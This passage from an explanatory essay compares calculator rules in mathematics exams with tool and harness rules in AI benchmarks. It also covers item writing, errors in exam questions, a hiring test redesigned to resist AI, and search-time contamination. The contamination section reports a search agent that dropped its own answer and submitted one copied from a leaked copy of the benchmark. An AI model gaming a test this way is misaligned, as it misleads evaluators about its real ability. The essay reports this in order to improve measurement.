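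That judgement is plausible, but the people making it had helped run the reform. Leigh-Lancaster managed mathematics at the state authority and was key to getting the policy adopted. Stacey led the main research project on the pilot, which received money and equipment from the Australian distributors of Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard and Casio calculators. The four teachers they consulted had also worked for years to make the change succeed. Their involvement is a reason to look for other evidence on whether the reform worked well, though it doesn't cast doubt on the dates and mark totals.

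Western Australia's exams have a calculator-free part and a part that assumes students have a computer algebra system (CAS). Kissane and colleagues found that few questions in recent papers required CAS for an efficient solution, especially in lower-level courses. A rule that assumes students have a tool achieves little if the questions don't make use of it. All the examiners they interviewed were to some degree frustrated with how students used the machines. Some teachers felt they had to teach certain topics twice, once with the calculator and once without. Most wanted the level of technology to stay the same or fall.

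### Reversals and other routes

Other examining bodies took less direct routes. The AP Calculus examination in the United States allowed calculators in 1983 and 1984, although no question required one, and then stopped allowing them. In 1993 it went straight to requiring scientific calculators, much as Victoria did with CAS, and from 1995 it required graphing calculators.

AP Calculus now has a split format too, with the proportions reversed. In the format used in 2025, students answered 30 of the 45 multiple-choice questions and four of the six longer ones without a calculator. For the rest, they needed a calculator that could plot a function in any window, find its zeros, and numerically compute derivatives and definite integrals. This rule sets a minimum without naming a brand, so students can choose a device and examiners still know what help everyone has.

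The SAT first permitted calculators in 1994. When the College Board redesigned the test in 2016, it put 20 of the 58 mathematics questions, about a third, in a section without calculators to assess fluency. Victoria's tool-free paper carries a similar share of marks. The digital SAT, which reached American students in 2024, dropped the separate section and allows calculators throughout. The testing software includes a Desmos graphing calculator.

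The SAT's built-in calculator makes access fairer by giving every student one. Students may still bring an approved calculator of their own, so the College Board guarantees a minimum but doesn't give everyone the same tools. The SAT has also dropped its no-calculator section, so students can use a calculator on every math question, and the test gives less evidence of how fluently they work by hand.

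England, by contrast, chose to remove calculators from its national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds. Pupils used to take one written paper with a calculator and one without. The government announced the change in 2012, to take effect in 2014, because it wanted children to be confident with written and mental arithmetic before they relied on a calculator.

A simple argument for the ban is that calculators do the work an arithmetic test is meant to measure. Research only weakly supports the other argument, that calculators damage children's arithmetic. The drawback of the ban is that tests can no longer include problems with realistic, awkward numbers unless pupils have time to work them out on paper.

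In 2026, France added a two-hour, calculator-free mathematics examination at the end of the penultimate year of secondary school. Part of it consists of quick questions on basic skills. Students who specialise in mathematics take another examination a year later, in which they can use a calculator. France thus tests students with and without calculators in different years instead of in two papers of the same examination. It had earlier tried a practical test for the baccalauréat, its school-leaving qualification, but Trouche and colleagues report that the authorities abandoned it because it was too difficult to organise and to prepare classes for.

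These changes show that an examining body can bring back a tool-free part after years of allowing calculators. They also show that permission to use a tool tends not to last if the body doesn't also decide what to do about the questions. The changes haven't moved steadily towards more technology. We can't use them to judge which rule produces better mathematicians, because most came with changes to other parts of the examination.

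### The same choices in AI benchmarks

AI developers often publish scores with and without tools, as they do for Humanity's Last Exam. This resembles Victoria's split, except that Victoria's examiners write different questions for the two papers, while the benchmark uses the same questions in both conditions. Using the same questions is better for measuring what the tool adds. But a question that becomes trivial with a code interpreter still counts towards the with-tools score, so publishing both scores does not guarantee that each measures something useful.

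Readers of a benchmark score need to know whether the model was allowed to use tools, as results from a mathematics contest show. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) bans calculators, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that can run Python can sometimes find the answer by checking every case, which a human contestant has no time to do. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME without tools and 99.5% with Python. The company warned readers not to compare the second figure with the scores of models that had no tools. Without that warning, readers could easily mistake the gap for a difference in mathematical ability.

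The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a similar case. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language that let a computer check each step, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points from models that read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limits. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. The 2025 conditions were much closer to those for human contestants, and that change is more interesting than the seven extra points.

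A tool ban is harder to check when the evaluator uses the model through a company's online service. Unlike an invigilator, who can see a calculator on a desk, the evaluator normally has to trust that the company has switched off search and code execution, unless it shares full records of what the system did.

For tests that allow tools, the main choice is whether to run every model in the same harness or let each developer build the best one it can. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, publish a comparison in which every model uses the same very simple harness, with little more than a command line. This is like giving every student the same calculator. When developers bring their own harnesses, the test is more like an exam where students choose their own devices. The results may be a better guide to what the systems can do, but they reveal less about the models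 inside them.

The same harness doesn't necessarily give every model the same chance. The interface to the PHREEQC chemistry simulator, for example, suited five of the six models but not Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Developers also train models to use particular tools and formats, so a common harness may suit one company's models better than another's. Students can practise with the Desmos calculator before the SAT, but a model has had no practice with a new harness unless its training included something similar.

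### How much difference a harness makes

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues published the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025 to study models, harnesses and benchmarks separately. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total. They recorded cost as well as accuracy because a harness can often raise a system's score by using more attempts or longer reasoning. In most of their comparisons, however, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy.

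A later result from the same project shows how much a harness can change a score. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers from the original code and data. In December 2025 Kapoor reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the project's own harness and 78% with Claude Code, a harness from the model's developer, Anthropic. Checking the answers by hand then raised the second score to 95%, because the automatic marking had rejected some correct work. A reader who saw only the first score would have thought the benchmark was still hard.

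The 36-point gap is larger than most differences between leading models. In the September 2026 figures for Humanity's Last Exam with tools, for comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 1.4 points. Other studies found smaller but still substantial harness effects:

- Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 software problems. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for a language model, including an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.
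- The research group Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.
- A simpler way of reading the PHREEQC simulator's output doubled Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score.

These are selected cases, and people are more likely to publish a large harness effect than a small one. The size of the effect also depends on the model. But these cases are enough to show that a ranking of models tested with different harnesses can change when every model uses the same one.

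Differences between calculators seem to matter less. Evans and colleagues describe some that affected individual questions. Some CAS calculators solved a trigonometric equation by giving one solution, while others gave a general formula for all the solutions, and the student had to pick out those in the required range. Some calculators displayed powers in an unusual form that students then copied down. In the early years of CAS, Victoria had experts on each approved device check the paper to make sure no brand had an overall advantage. Nobody published a reliable estimate of the remaining differences between brands, and the pilot couldn't provide one because each brand was used in a different school. But when some Victorian students later took the second paper in software on a computer, their scores looked much like those of students with hand-held calculators.

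The likely reason is that a calculator leaves the student in charge of reading the question, deciding what to enter and carrying on by hand if the machine fails. A harness controls much more, including which parts of a file the model receives, how many steps the model can take, what it keeps in its notes and whether it can try again after an error, so choosing a harness matters more than choosing between two brands of CAS.

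Benchmark designers can borrow Victoria's checking procedure by running a sample of items through several harnesses before publication and reading the failures. If every model fails an item in one harness but most solve it in another, the problem is probably in the interface. The designers should fix that problem first if the benchmark is meant to compare models.

### From the construct to the rule

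Writing down what the score is for largely settles which rule to choose. Whatever the rule, anyone reporting a score should name the exact model and its settings, the version of the harness and every tool in it. They should also state whether the model had internet access, which sites were blocked, and the limits on steps, text, time and spending. Finally, they should give the date, the number of attempts per item and how the scorer combined them, because a "best of five" score and an average of five runs can differ as much as scores from two harnesses.

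The table has no row for permitting tools without requiring them. A leaderboard that ranks tool-free and tool-using entries together has the same problem as an exam in which only half the students have a CAS. Permitting tools can work for a short transition, as it did in Victoria in 1997, if the designer checks that the tool gives little advantage on the questions. Otherwise, publishing two separate rankings is better.

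| What readers want to learn | Rule | What the report must also disclose |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do alone | Ban tools | How evaluators switched tools off and checked that they stayed off |
| How much a tool adds | Run the same items with and without it, changing nothing else | Both scores, the items gained and lost, and any unavoidable difference in instructions or limits |
| Which model works best with a given set of tools | Supply one common harness | The harness code, the models its makers developed it with, and how often each model failed because of the interface |
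| The most a developer's system can achieve | Assume tools and let each developer use its best harness | Who tuned the harness and on which items, and the cost per task |
| Which product to buy | Assume tools and test each product as sold | The default settings, refusals, and any second model that answers in place of the first |
| Whether a system has both unaided skill and skill with tools | Split the test, with items written for each part | A separate score for each part, and its weight in any total |

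## Writing questions that still need the ability

Once examiners assume that everyone has a tool, they have to replace the questions it can answer by itself. They have to change what they ask students to do, not just make the numbers harder, because a computer algebra system (CAS) differentiates a complicated function as easily as a simple one.

A student with a CAS can find the greatest value of the earlier cubic, f(x) = x³ − 6x² + 9x + 1, between 0 and 5 with one command. An examiner could instead ask for which positive values of b the function, on the interval from 0 to b, is greatest at the right-hand end. The curve rises until x = 1, falls until x = 3 and then rises again, so the right-hand end is highest if b is at most 1, or once the curve has climbed back to its height at x = 1. A CAS can find where that happens by solving f(b) = 5, which gives b = 1 and b = 4. But the student has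 to think of solving that equation and then turn the two numbers into the answer, 0 < b ≤ 1 or b ≥ 4. A student with a CAS can answer the first question without knowing that the greatest value may be at an endpoint, but needs that idea to answer the second.

An examiner can go further and leave out the formula, so that students have nothing to type into a CAS. For example, a question could describe a smooth curve with only two level points between x = 0 and x = 5, a peak of height 5 at x = 1 and a dip at x = 3, and ask what else a student needs to know to find the greatest value on the interval. The answer is the height at x = 5.

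### How Victoria rewrote its questions

Victoria's examiners have used both of these techniques since they began to assume that calculus students have CAS. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey, along with the four teachers they consulted, report that questions now often use letters, or *parameters*, in place of numbers. More questions ask for an expression instead of a number. A 2019 question describes a box of n marbles, k of them red and the rest green, and asks for the probability of drawing two of the same colour. If the first marble is not put back, the answer is (k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)) / (n(n − 1)). A CAS can simplify that expression, but the student has to do the counting that produces it.

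A question from 2022 shows how much can remain after the CAS has done the algebra. The function, in VCAA's *2022 VCE Mathematical Methods 2 external assessment report*, is V(x) = x(b − 2x)(a − 2x). (VCAA is the state's exam authority.) This is the volume of an open box folded from an a-by-b sheet after someone cuts a square of side x from each corner. To find the largest volume, a student sets the derivative to zero, and the CAS returns two values of x:

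x = (a + b ± √(a² − ab + b²)) / 6

For a sheet measuring 1 by 2, the two possible values are about 0.21 and 0.79. Two squares of side 0.79 don't fit along an edge of length 1, so the smaller value must be right. Only 34% of students chose the correct option, and another 34% chose the same wrong one.

Examiners also ask students to set up a problem before solving it. One of the teachers welcomed questions in which students build an equation and then solve it with the CAS, and said that exam papers from a decade or more earlier had none. Routine steps also earn fewer marks. Students have a minute and a half per mark on the paper that allows CAS, so anyone who solves a one-mark matrix equation by hand runs short of time. Examiners can now use a wider range of functions, including some that students have never learned to integrate by hand. This reduces some of the underrepresentation caused by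 having to choose functions with convenient coefficients.

Examiners don't make these changes just because a tool arrives. When graphing calculators became standard in Denmark, Victoria and the International Baccalaureate, only two of six mathematics examinations showed any significant change in the types of skill they tested. Examiners could have asked fewer routine questions, but they mostly wrote questions as they had before. In a 1999 study of undergraduate calculus, described by Malone, Haimes and colleagues (2002), Anderson, Bloom, Mueller and Pedler had expected analysis and interpretation to become more important in assessment. Perhaps examiners could put off changing their questions because students with graphing calculators still had to do the algebra themselves.

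Even supporters of the reform disagree about whether particular questions still work. One multiple-choice question from 2019 asked for an expression equal to log_x(y) + log_z(y). A student who knows nothing about changing the base of a logarithm can use the CAS to check each option. One teacher thought this left the question with little purpose. Another thought it still had significant value, because fluent students would finish much sooner. But if the test-taker is an AI model that can try every option in a second, speed no longer distinguishes fluency from trial and error.

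### From 85% to 52% to 34%

Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey use three multiple-choice questions to show how the demands on students grew. Each is about the graph of a simple polynomial and comes from near the end of the multiple-choice section, where students expect harder questions.

The 2004 question gave the function in full and asked about a feature of its graph at a particular place. Students could reason from the general shape of such graphs or draw this one on their graphing calculators and look. Eighty-five percent answered correctly.

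In 2011, when everyone had CAS, the closest equivalent question gave an equation with an unknown constant term, w, and asked for a range of values of w. 52% answered correctly. SmarterEd, a question bank for Australian teachers, has an item that fits the description: for which w does x³ − 9x² + 15x + w = 0 have only one solution? The derivative is 3(x − 1)(x − 5), so the curve has a peak at x = 1, of height w + 7, and a dip at x = 5, of height w − 25. The curve crosses the horizontal axis only once if both points are above the axis (w > 25) or both are below it (w < −7).

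Many students saw the word "solution" and told the CAS to solve for x. Hand-held calculators of the time got stuck. More powerful software returned a long formula with complex numbers, which was no use to students at this level. The CAS could still help students who used it to find something else, such as the turning points. Some students used a slider to move the curve up and down and watched for when it crossed the axis only once. Teachers and markers first noticed students doing this that year.

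The 2012 question removed the formula as well. It gave only the type of function and some information about its peak and dip, and again asked for a range of values. In an invented example of the same kind, a cubic has a peak of height 4 and a dip of height −2, and students have to find the values of c for which f(x) + c = 0 has exactly one solution. Adding c moves the curve up by c, so the answer is c > 2 or c < −4. This kind of question takes less calculation than the 2011 item, but only 34% of students got the actual 2012 question right.

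Each question had five options, so some of those students were guessing. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 81%, 40% and 18% of students knew it in the three years. Wrong options usually attract some people more than others, so these figures are rough, but they make the last question look even harder.

The falling percentages do not prove that the questions now test deeper understanding, because a percentage would also fall if a question were badly worded or covered something the course never taught. The three questions were also chosen as illustrations, and different students answered them each year.

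The change from 2004 to 2011 seems to have changed the construct. Reading a feature off a given graph is a different ability from working out how a family of graphs behaves, and a student could be good at only the first. The 2011 and 2012 questions are much more alike. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey think both need the same conceptual analysis, and skill with the CAS earns no credit in the later one. If the construct is understanding how the height of a curve determines its number of solutions, the 2012 question is the purer test. The 18-point drop may mean that some students in 2011 found the answer with the CAS without fully understanding it. But it may equally mean that unfamiliar notation put off students who did understand, which would be irrelevant difficulty.

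To find out which explanation is right, an exam board could give the same students a version with numbers and a version with letters, both without a CAS, and interview some of those who solved only the version with numbers. It could also check whether students who did well on the rest of the paper tended to get the 2012 question right. The published account includes none of this, so we can say only that the rewriting stopped a CAS command from answering the question and that the rewritten question was much harder.

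All four teachers thought the paper with CAS had become more demanding, and they were concerned, to varying degrees, that the course might no longer suit its intended students. About 16,000 students a year take it, many because university courses in science, economics or medicine require it. A question on the 2021 paper asked when the area between two curves, one containing an unknown a, would equal one third. Once a passes 1, the curves cross inside the interval, so the student has to calculate the area in two parts. Only 2% of students got full marks. Such a question may identify the very best students, but it shows little about the other 98% except that they didn't finish it.

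### What the critics found

The harshest published criticism of these exams comes from two mathematicians, Burkard Polster and Marty Ross. Their *Critique of Victorian VCE Mathematics Exams* (December 2022) lists five major errors in that year's papers for Mathematical Methods and the more advanced Specialist Mathematics. One question gave a coffee machine's mean time to dispense 25 cups as 9 seconds, when the examiners meant 9 seconds per cup. Another described a cubic polynomial with real coefficients and roots a, b and c, where b was real, and asked which of several statements must be true. None of them must be, since all are false when the roots are 1, 2 and 3. An almost identical error had appeared the year before.

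The polynomial error illustrates a danger of general questions. A question with letters has to be correct for every case, including those the writer didn't think of, so the writer can't check it by working out a single case, as they could with numbers. One of the other errors also involved a parameter, in a question about the domain of a function A(k). But the remaining three were in statistics questions and had nothing obvious to do with CAS, so the new style of question doesn't explain all the errors.

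Polster and Ross also object to the effect of CAS on questions that contain no errors. They call one a pointless test of button-pushing and another reasonable in principle but "made pointless by CAS". They dismiss a 14-mark question with a real-world story as "pseudo-modelling" that students could answer almost entirely on the calculator. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the teacher's praise of the newer questions for making students set up the problem. The mark allocation partly supports Polster and Ross. On the 2022 Methods paper with CAS, 43 of the 80 marks came from questions or parts worth a single mark, and only 17 from parts worth three or four. When a long modelling question is split into one-mark steps, the examiner has usually done much of the setting up already.

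The critics are sometimes too severe on individual questions. *The 2014 Mathematical Methods Exam 2*, an earlier commentary on the same website, mocks a question about the area enclosed by y = x(x + 2)(x − 4) and the horizontal axis. Since 40% of students got it wrong, the commentary calls it a good test of whether teachers had programmed their students' calculators correctly. With an ordinary CAS, though, the question tests whether students notice that part of the region lies below the axis. A student who just integrates from −2 to 4 gets −36, which can't be an area. The correct answer is 148/3. The question becomes worthless only if the student has a ready-made program for areas.

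The exam authority has now decided to deal with those programs through its tool rule, which shows that rewriting questions wasn't enough by itself. According to VCAA's *Notice to Schools 52* (2026), it will restrict custom functions on CAS calculators in mathematics exams from 2027, after feedback from nearly 800 teachers and students.

The same commentary praises one question from 2014, about the functions (x − 3)(x − 1)(x² + 3) and x⁴ − 8x, for requiring some mathematical thought. The graph of the first is the graph of the second shifted one unit to the right. A CAS will expand the brackets, but a student who spots the shift understands something the expansion alone doesn't show.

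An official review eventually confirmed the five errors of 2022. An earlier review by the consultancy Deloitte examined how the VCAA had developed the papers, but the redacted report, Deloitte (2025), does not assess the mathematics. After 73 university mathematicians signed an open letter and more errors appeared in the 2023 papers, the state's education department appointed a new panel, which asked seven independent experts to examine the questions. Bennett, Mendelovits and Schneier (2024), in *Independent Review into the Victorian Curriculum and Assessment Authority's Examination-Setting Policies, Processes*, report that for each of the five questions, all or all but one of the experts found errors. In May 2024, the VCAA announced in *Notice to Schools 58* (2024) that it had republished the papers with those questions blacked out.

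The experts agreed less with the critics about the 2023 questions. The critics had challenged 14 questions in the two calculus courses, and all seven experts found three of them acceptable. Most of the others were badly worded, but the experts thought the intended meaning of some was still clear.

The most useful finding for people who write test items is that most of the errors were already in the first drafts and survived every later review. Bennett and colleagues also found that examiners had given up mathematical precision in some questions to make the wording easier for students. They recommended including more university mathematicians among the writers and reviewers, and having an academic who had taken no part in developing the paper check the print-ready version. A reviewer who has followed a question through several drafts knows what it is supposed to say, and can easily read that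 instead of what is printed.

### A hiring test that had to beat the company's own models

Victoria's examiners had years to adapt to each new calculator, while Anthropic has had months to adapt one of its hiring tests to each new model. The test is for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, a January 2026 article by the test's designer, Tristan Hume, explains how it had to change. Hume writes that candidates take the test at home and may use AI, as they would at work. The score therefore measures a person and a model together, which is what Perkins wanted schools to assess. But Anthropic is hiring only the person, so the test has to leave room for a person to do better than the model would alone.

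Hume wrote the first version in two weeks, after a Twitter post in November 2023 brought in more promising applicants than the team could interview. He wanted the test to be fun and to resemble the job, without requiring specialist knowledge that a good engineer could pick up later. He also wanted it to give candidates many chances to show skill, so that nobody's result depended on a single insight, and to have enough depth that even the strongest wouldn't finish.

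Candidates received a simulated chip, written in Python, and a slow program that searched through branching data structures called trees. They had four hours to make the program run in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip had multiple processing cores, could apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and could carry out several different instructions in the same cycle, but the starting program used none of these features. Candidates also had to find a bug before they could begin.

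About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Hume considers it predictive of job performance. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, worked around a compiler bug that was delaying a launch. Anthropic also hired several of the team's best engineers straight from university because they did well on the test. These results are encouraging, but Hume knows only how the people he hired turned out, and nobody knows how well the rejected candidates would have done.

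By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in Claude Code. Then a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume used Opus 4 to find where the model began to struggle, and started a second version of the task from there. He removed the multicore part, which the model had already solved, and added new features to the chip. He also cut the time to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule. The new version put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code.

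The test stayed useful for several months. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 then passed Anthropic's threshold in under an hour, but stopped because it had concluded, like most people who took the test, that the chip couldn't move data any faster. When Hume told the model how few cycles were possible, it found the trick that got around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best result any human had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

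Hume released the original problem for anyone to try, with cycle counts comparable to those of the second version. Lower numbers are better.

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in a harness built for long runs | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, a casual session in Claude Code (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the long-run harness | 1,579 |
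| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the long-run harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Opus 4.5 used 24% fewer cycles in its best run than in the casual session. Sonnet 4.5, given much more time, also beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result. A designer who tests a draft in one quick session can therefore badly underestimate how well a model can do on it. The best human solution with unlimited time was still substantially faster than any of these.

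Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he didn't want to accept that people could stand out only without the tools they would have at work. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code does alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem. The model would be far ahead by then, so a candidate's best strategy might be to just watch it work.

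For his next attempt at a new test, Hume took one of the trickiest problems he had solved at Anthropic, which involved rearranging a table of data on a chip without making several operations compete for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead of the data, which Hume hadn't thought of. When he changed the problem to rule that out, the model no longer found the best solution, but it solved the problem once he gave it a longer thinking budget. Hume had worked out his own solution from first principles, but engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with the same difficulty, so the model had probably seen plenty about it in training.

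Hume therefore turned to stranger problems, modeled on Zachtronics puzzle games, in which players write programs for very limited machines. In one of these games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can remember one or two numbers. He wrote a set of puzzles that candidates must solve with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform the model. He supplied no debugging tools. Candidates can add a few print statements or have a model build a debugger in minutes, and the test includes deciding which is worth the time.

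Hume reports that scores on the new test match the quality of candidates' previous work well, though he gives no figures and calls the results early. Because the test consists of many separate puzzles, one unlucky mistake may also matter less. But he gave up one of his original goals, realism, which he writes "may be a luxury we no longer have." Nobody at Anthropic programs a ten-instruction chip. He says performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying code that Claude has written. These skills are hard to test objectively in two hours.

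In Messick's terms, Hume accepted construct underrepresentation to get rid of irrelevant easiness. This may be a good trade-off for a company choosing whom to interview, because it needs only a score that goes up with ability at the job. It is much worse for a benchmark whose readers want to know whether a model can do the job, because a model might fail every puzzle and still be an excellent performance engineer. The benefit may also be temporary, since Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5 and nothing in Hume's account shows that the puzzles would be hard for them.

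### Selecting items that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam applied a similar idea to a benchmark for models. Its organisers kept some questions private. They also tried each proposed question on several leading models of 2024 and rejected any that the models answered correctly. This selection made the exam hard for less than two years. Leading models scored below 10% when it came out in early 2025, but by late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

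This kind of selection also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer to one is marked wrong and the question is kept. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 20 have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 90% of the 980 sound ones. The filter removes 882 sound questions and leaves 98, but it keeps all 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to 17%. As models improve, fewer sound questions survive and that share grows. Victoria's reviewers missed errors in questions that nobody had selected for difficulty, so a benchmark that does select for difficulty needs more checking than an ordinary exam.

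The filter can also distort comparisons between models. If a designer drops every question that one model solves, that model will score zero on the rest, apart from luck on repeated attempts. An equally able model will solve some of them, because the two don't fail on exactly the same questions. The fairest course is to filter against several models from different developers and to keep some questions that they can already answer. A benchmark needs questions that separate the models its readers want to compare, and unlike Hume's test, it can include some that the best model solves.

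### Checking a draft item

Victoria's errors and Hume's failed replacement suggest a series of checks to make before an item goes into a test. The checks take longer than writing the item, so it makes sense to begin with the quickest ones.

1. Write down which step needs the ability in the construct statement. For the cubic with the unknown endpoint, it is comparing the hump with the right-hand end. If the writer can't name such a step, the item probably has none.
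2. Solve the item in the laziest way the tool allows. Enter the question as it stands, test every option in turn, and look for clues in the form of the options. In SmarterEd's version of the 2011 item, only one option consists of two separate ranges, so a student who knows that the answer must have that form needs no calculation. That is acceptable if the form is what the item is meant to test.
3. Ask a subject expert who hasn't seen the answer key to solve the item from the final printed wording. If the item contains letters, the expert should try awkward values, including zero, equal values and the simplest numbers that satisfy the conditions. Trying 1, 2 and 3 would have exposed the faulty polynomial question.
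4. Run the strongest available model with all the permitted tools, a good harness and far more time than test-takers will have, and do so several times. Then tell it what result is achievable, as Hume did, and see whether it gets further. If it succeeds, read how. It may have used the intended ability, found a legitimate route the writer missed, or recognised a well-known problem in disguise. (It may also have found a leaked answer, which needs checks of its own.)
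5. If every model fails, check the answer key, the wording and the harness before calling the item hard.
6. Try the item on people like those who will take the test, or on a range of weaker and stronger models, within the real time limit. An item that almost nobody solves says little about most test-takers. One that weak test-takers solve as often as strong ones is probably measuring something else.
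7. Compare the finished item with the work that the test is supposed to represent, and record what the rewriting removed. If it has replaced an engineer's job with a puzzle, anyone who uses the score needs to know that.

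## Checking that right answers were earned

A sound question can still produce a misleading mark. The greatest value of the earlier cubic between 0 and 5 is 21, but a student may write 21 without having worked it out. The tool may supply the answer, as when a file on the student's calculator contains the worked solution from a practice paper. A marker who looks only for the number 21 may accept wrong work, such as a statement that the maximum occurs at x = 21. The answer key may also be wrong. An examiner who forgot to check the endpoint would put 5 in the key, so students who made the same mistake would earn the mark and those who correctly answered 21 would lose it.

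All of this happens in AI benchmarks too, and a list of final marks doesn't reveal any of it.

### Stored files and written working

Victoria's students have been able to take a lot of stored material into the exam that allows CAS. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey report that, besides templates for standard calculations, some students carry programs that solve particular types of question, and students can load extra apps onto their devices. Some apps may run only on certain brands, so examiners have had to keep track of both the apps and each device's built-in functions. A student who wrote a program to solve a type of question probably understands the method, but a friend who copied it may not, even though both will give the same answer.

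The examiners' main defence is to tell candidates that "where more than 1 mark is available, appropriate working must be shown". Assessors then split the marks between formulating the problem, computing the result and interpreting it. Suppose a question about the open box from the 2022 paper were worth three marks. A student might earn one for writing the volume as a function of x, one for finding the two values of x where the derivative is zero, and one for rejecting the value that doesn't fit on the sheet. The CAS does only the computing, so a bare answer from a stored program would earn little.

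One teacher said the rule makes some of his students reluctant to use CAS, even on the paper that assumes it, because they fear losing marks for missing working. He teaches them to write down the mathematics that justifies each step and to leave out the calculator's command syntax. In an early experiment with CAS in university exams, Boers and Jones likewise found that students underused the machine more often than they overused it.

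The rule also doesn't apply to questions or parts worth one mark, which made up more than half of the 2022 Methods paper with CAS.

### An exam that recorded the software

Written working is only the student's account of what the machine did. From 2013 to 2021, Victoria ran a trial that gave assessors more direct evidence. Students used Mathematica, a computer mathematics program, to take the exam that allows CAS. Each student's exam paper was a *notebook*, a file that mixes text, graphs and calculations. Students answered multiple-choice questions with on-screen buttons and typed everything else into cells for computation or comment.

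Assessors could therefore see how a student had set up a problem, what the software returned, and how the student interpreted the result. Students taking the ordinary paper had to copy results across by hand, often inaccurately, whereas in the notebook the output counted as working.

In the first year, 62 volunteers from five schools took this version, while more than 15,000 students took the same questions on paper. In *Comparing the Score Distribution of a Trial Computer-Based Examination Cohort*, Zoanetti, Les and Leigh-Lancaster (2014) checked whether the format made the exam easier or harder by comparing students who had done equally well on the tool-free paper, which everyone had also taken. They found no significant difference in scores between the two formats. If the format had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found about half the time.

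This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because an average over 62 students is imprecise. Chance could produce a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, or somewhat less after the adjustment for ability. One of the 22 multiple-choice questions looked easier for the computer group, though a computer gave no obvious advantage on it. Zoanetti and colleagues suggest that the trial's teachers, who worked closely together, may have taught the same approach to it.

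The trial ended for practical reasons. Only about 3% of the subject's students took part, even after the trial had spread to between 10 and 20 schools. The exam authority had to build each paper for one company's software, and schools needed technical expertise to run it securely. The trial often depended on one enthusiastic teacher in each school, and colleagues couldn't always continue it when that teacher left. The pandemic added to the pressure.

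This kind of record is easy to keep for AI models because the harness can save every tool call and result, but reading it takes more work.

### When a search finds the test's own answers

A model with a search engine doesn't need a stored file, because somebody may have posted the test's questions and answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied this problem with three search agents from the company Perplexity. They ran the agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They logged every web address the agents retrieved and flagged those that contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. (Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets and models.)

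The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam, and submitted the answer from the copy.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did much better on the flagged questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This matched control removed one website instead of the whole tool. A fall of that size on about 3% of the questions lowers the overall score by roughly half a point at most. That is a small effect, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were only 2.2 points apart on the same exam.

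The usual protections had not worked. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their official datasets and include a marker text that helps developers keep the questions out of training data, but other people had uploaded unrestricted copies, some with the marker removed.

Checking web addresses is a crude way to find leaks, since other sites may also have the answers and a page on Hugging Face may not. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore looked at what the pages contained. They ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had another AI model judge whether each page gave the answer away. Pages that merely repeated the question didn't reliably help. Pages with the answer did. On MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams, the agent had the right answer 8% of the time when it found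 such a page and 90% of the time one step later. (The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted having no answer yet as wrong.)

The amount of leakage varied widely. The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to under 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Wang and colleagues put score inflation at up to 4% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high for copied answers alone, since the team detected explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most.

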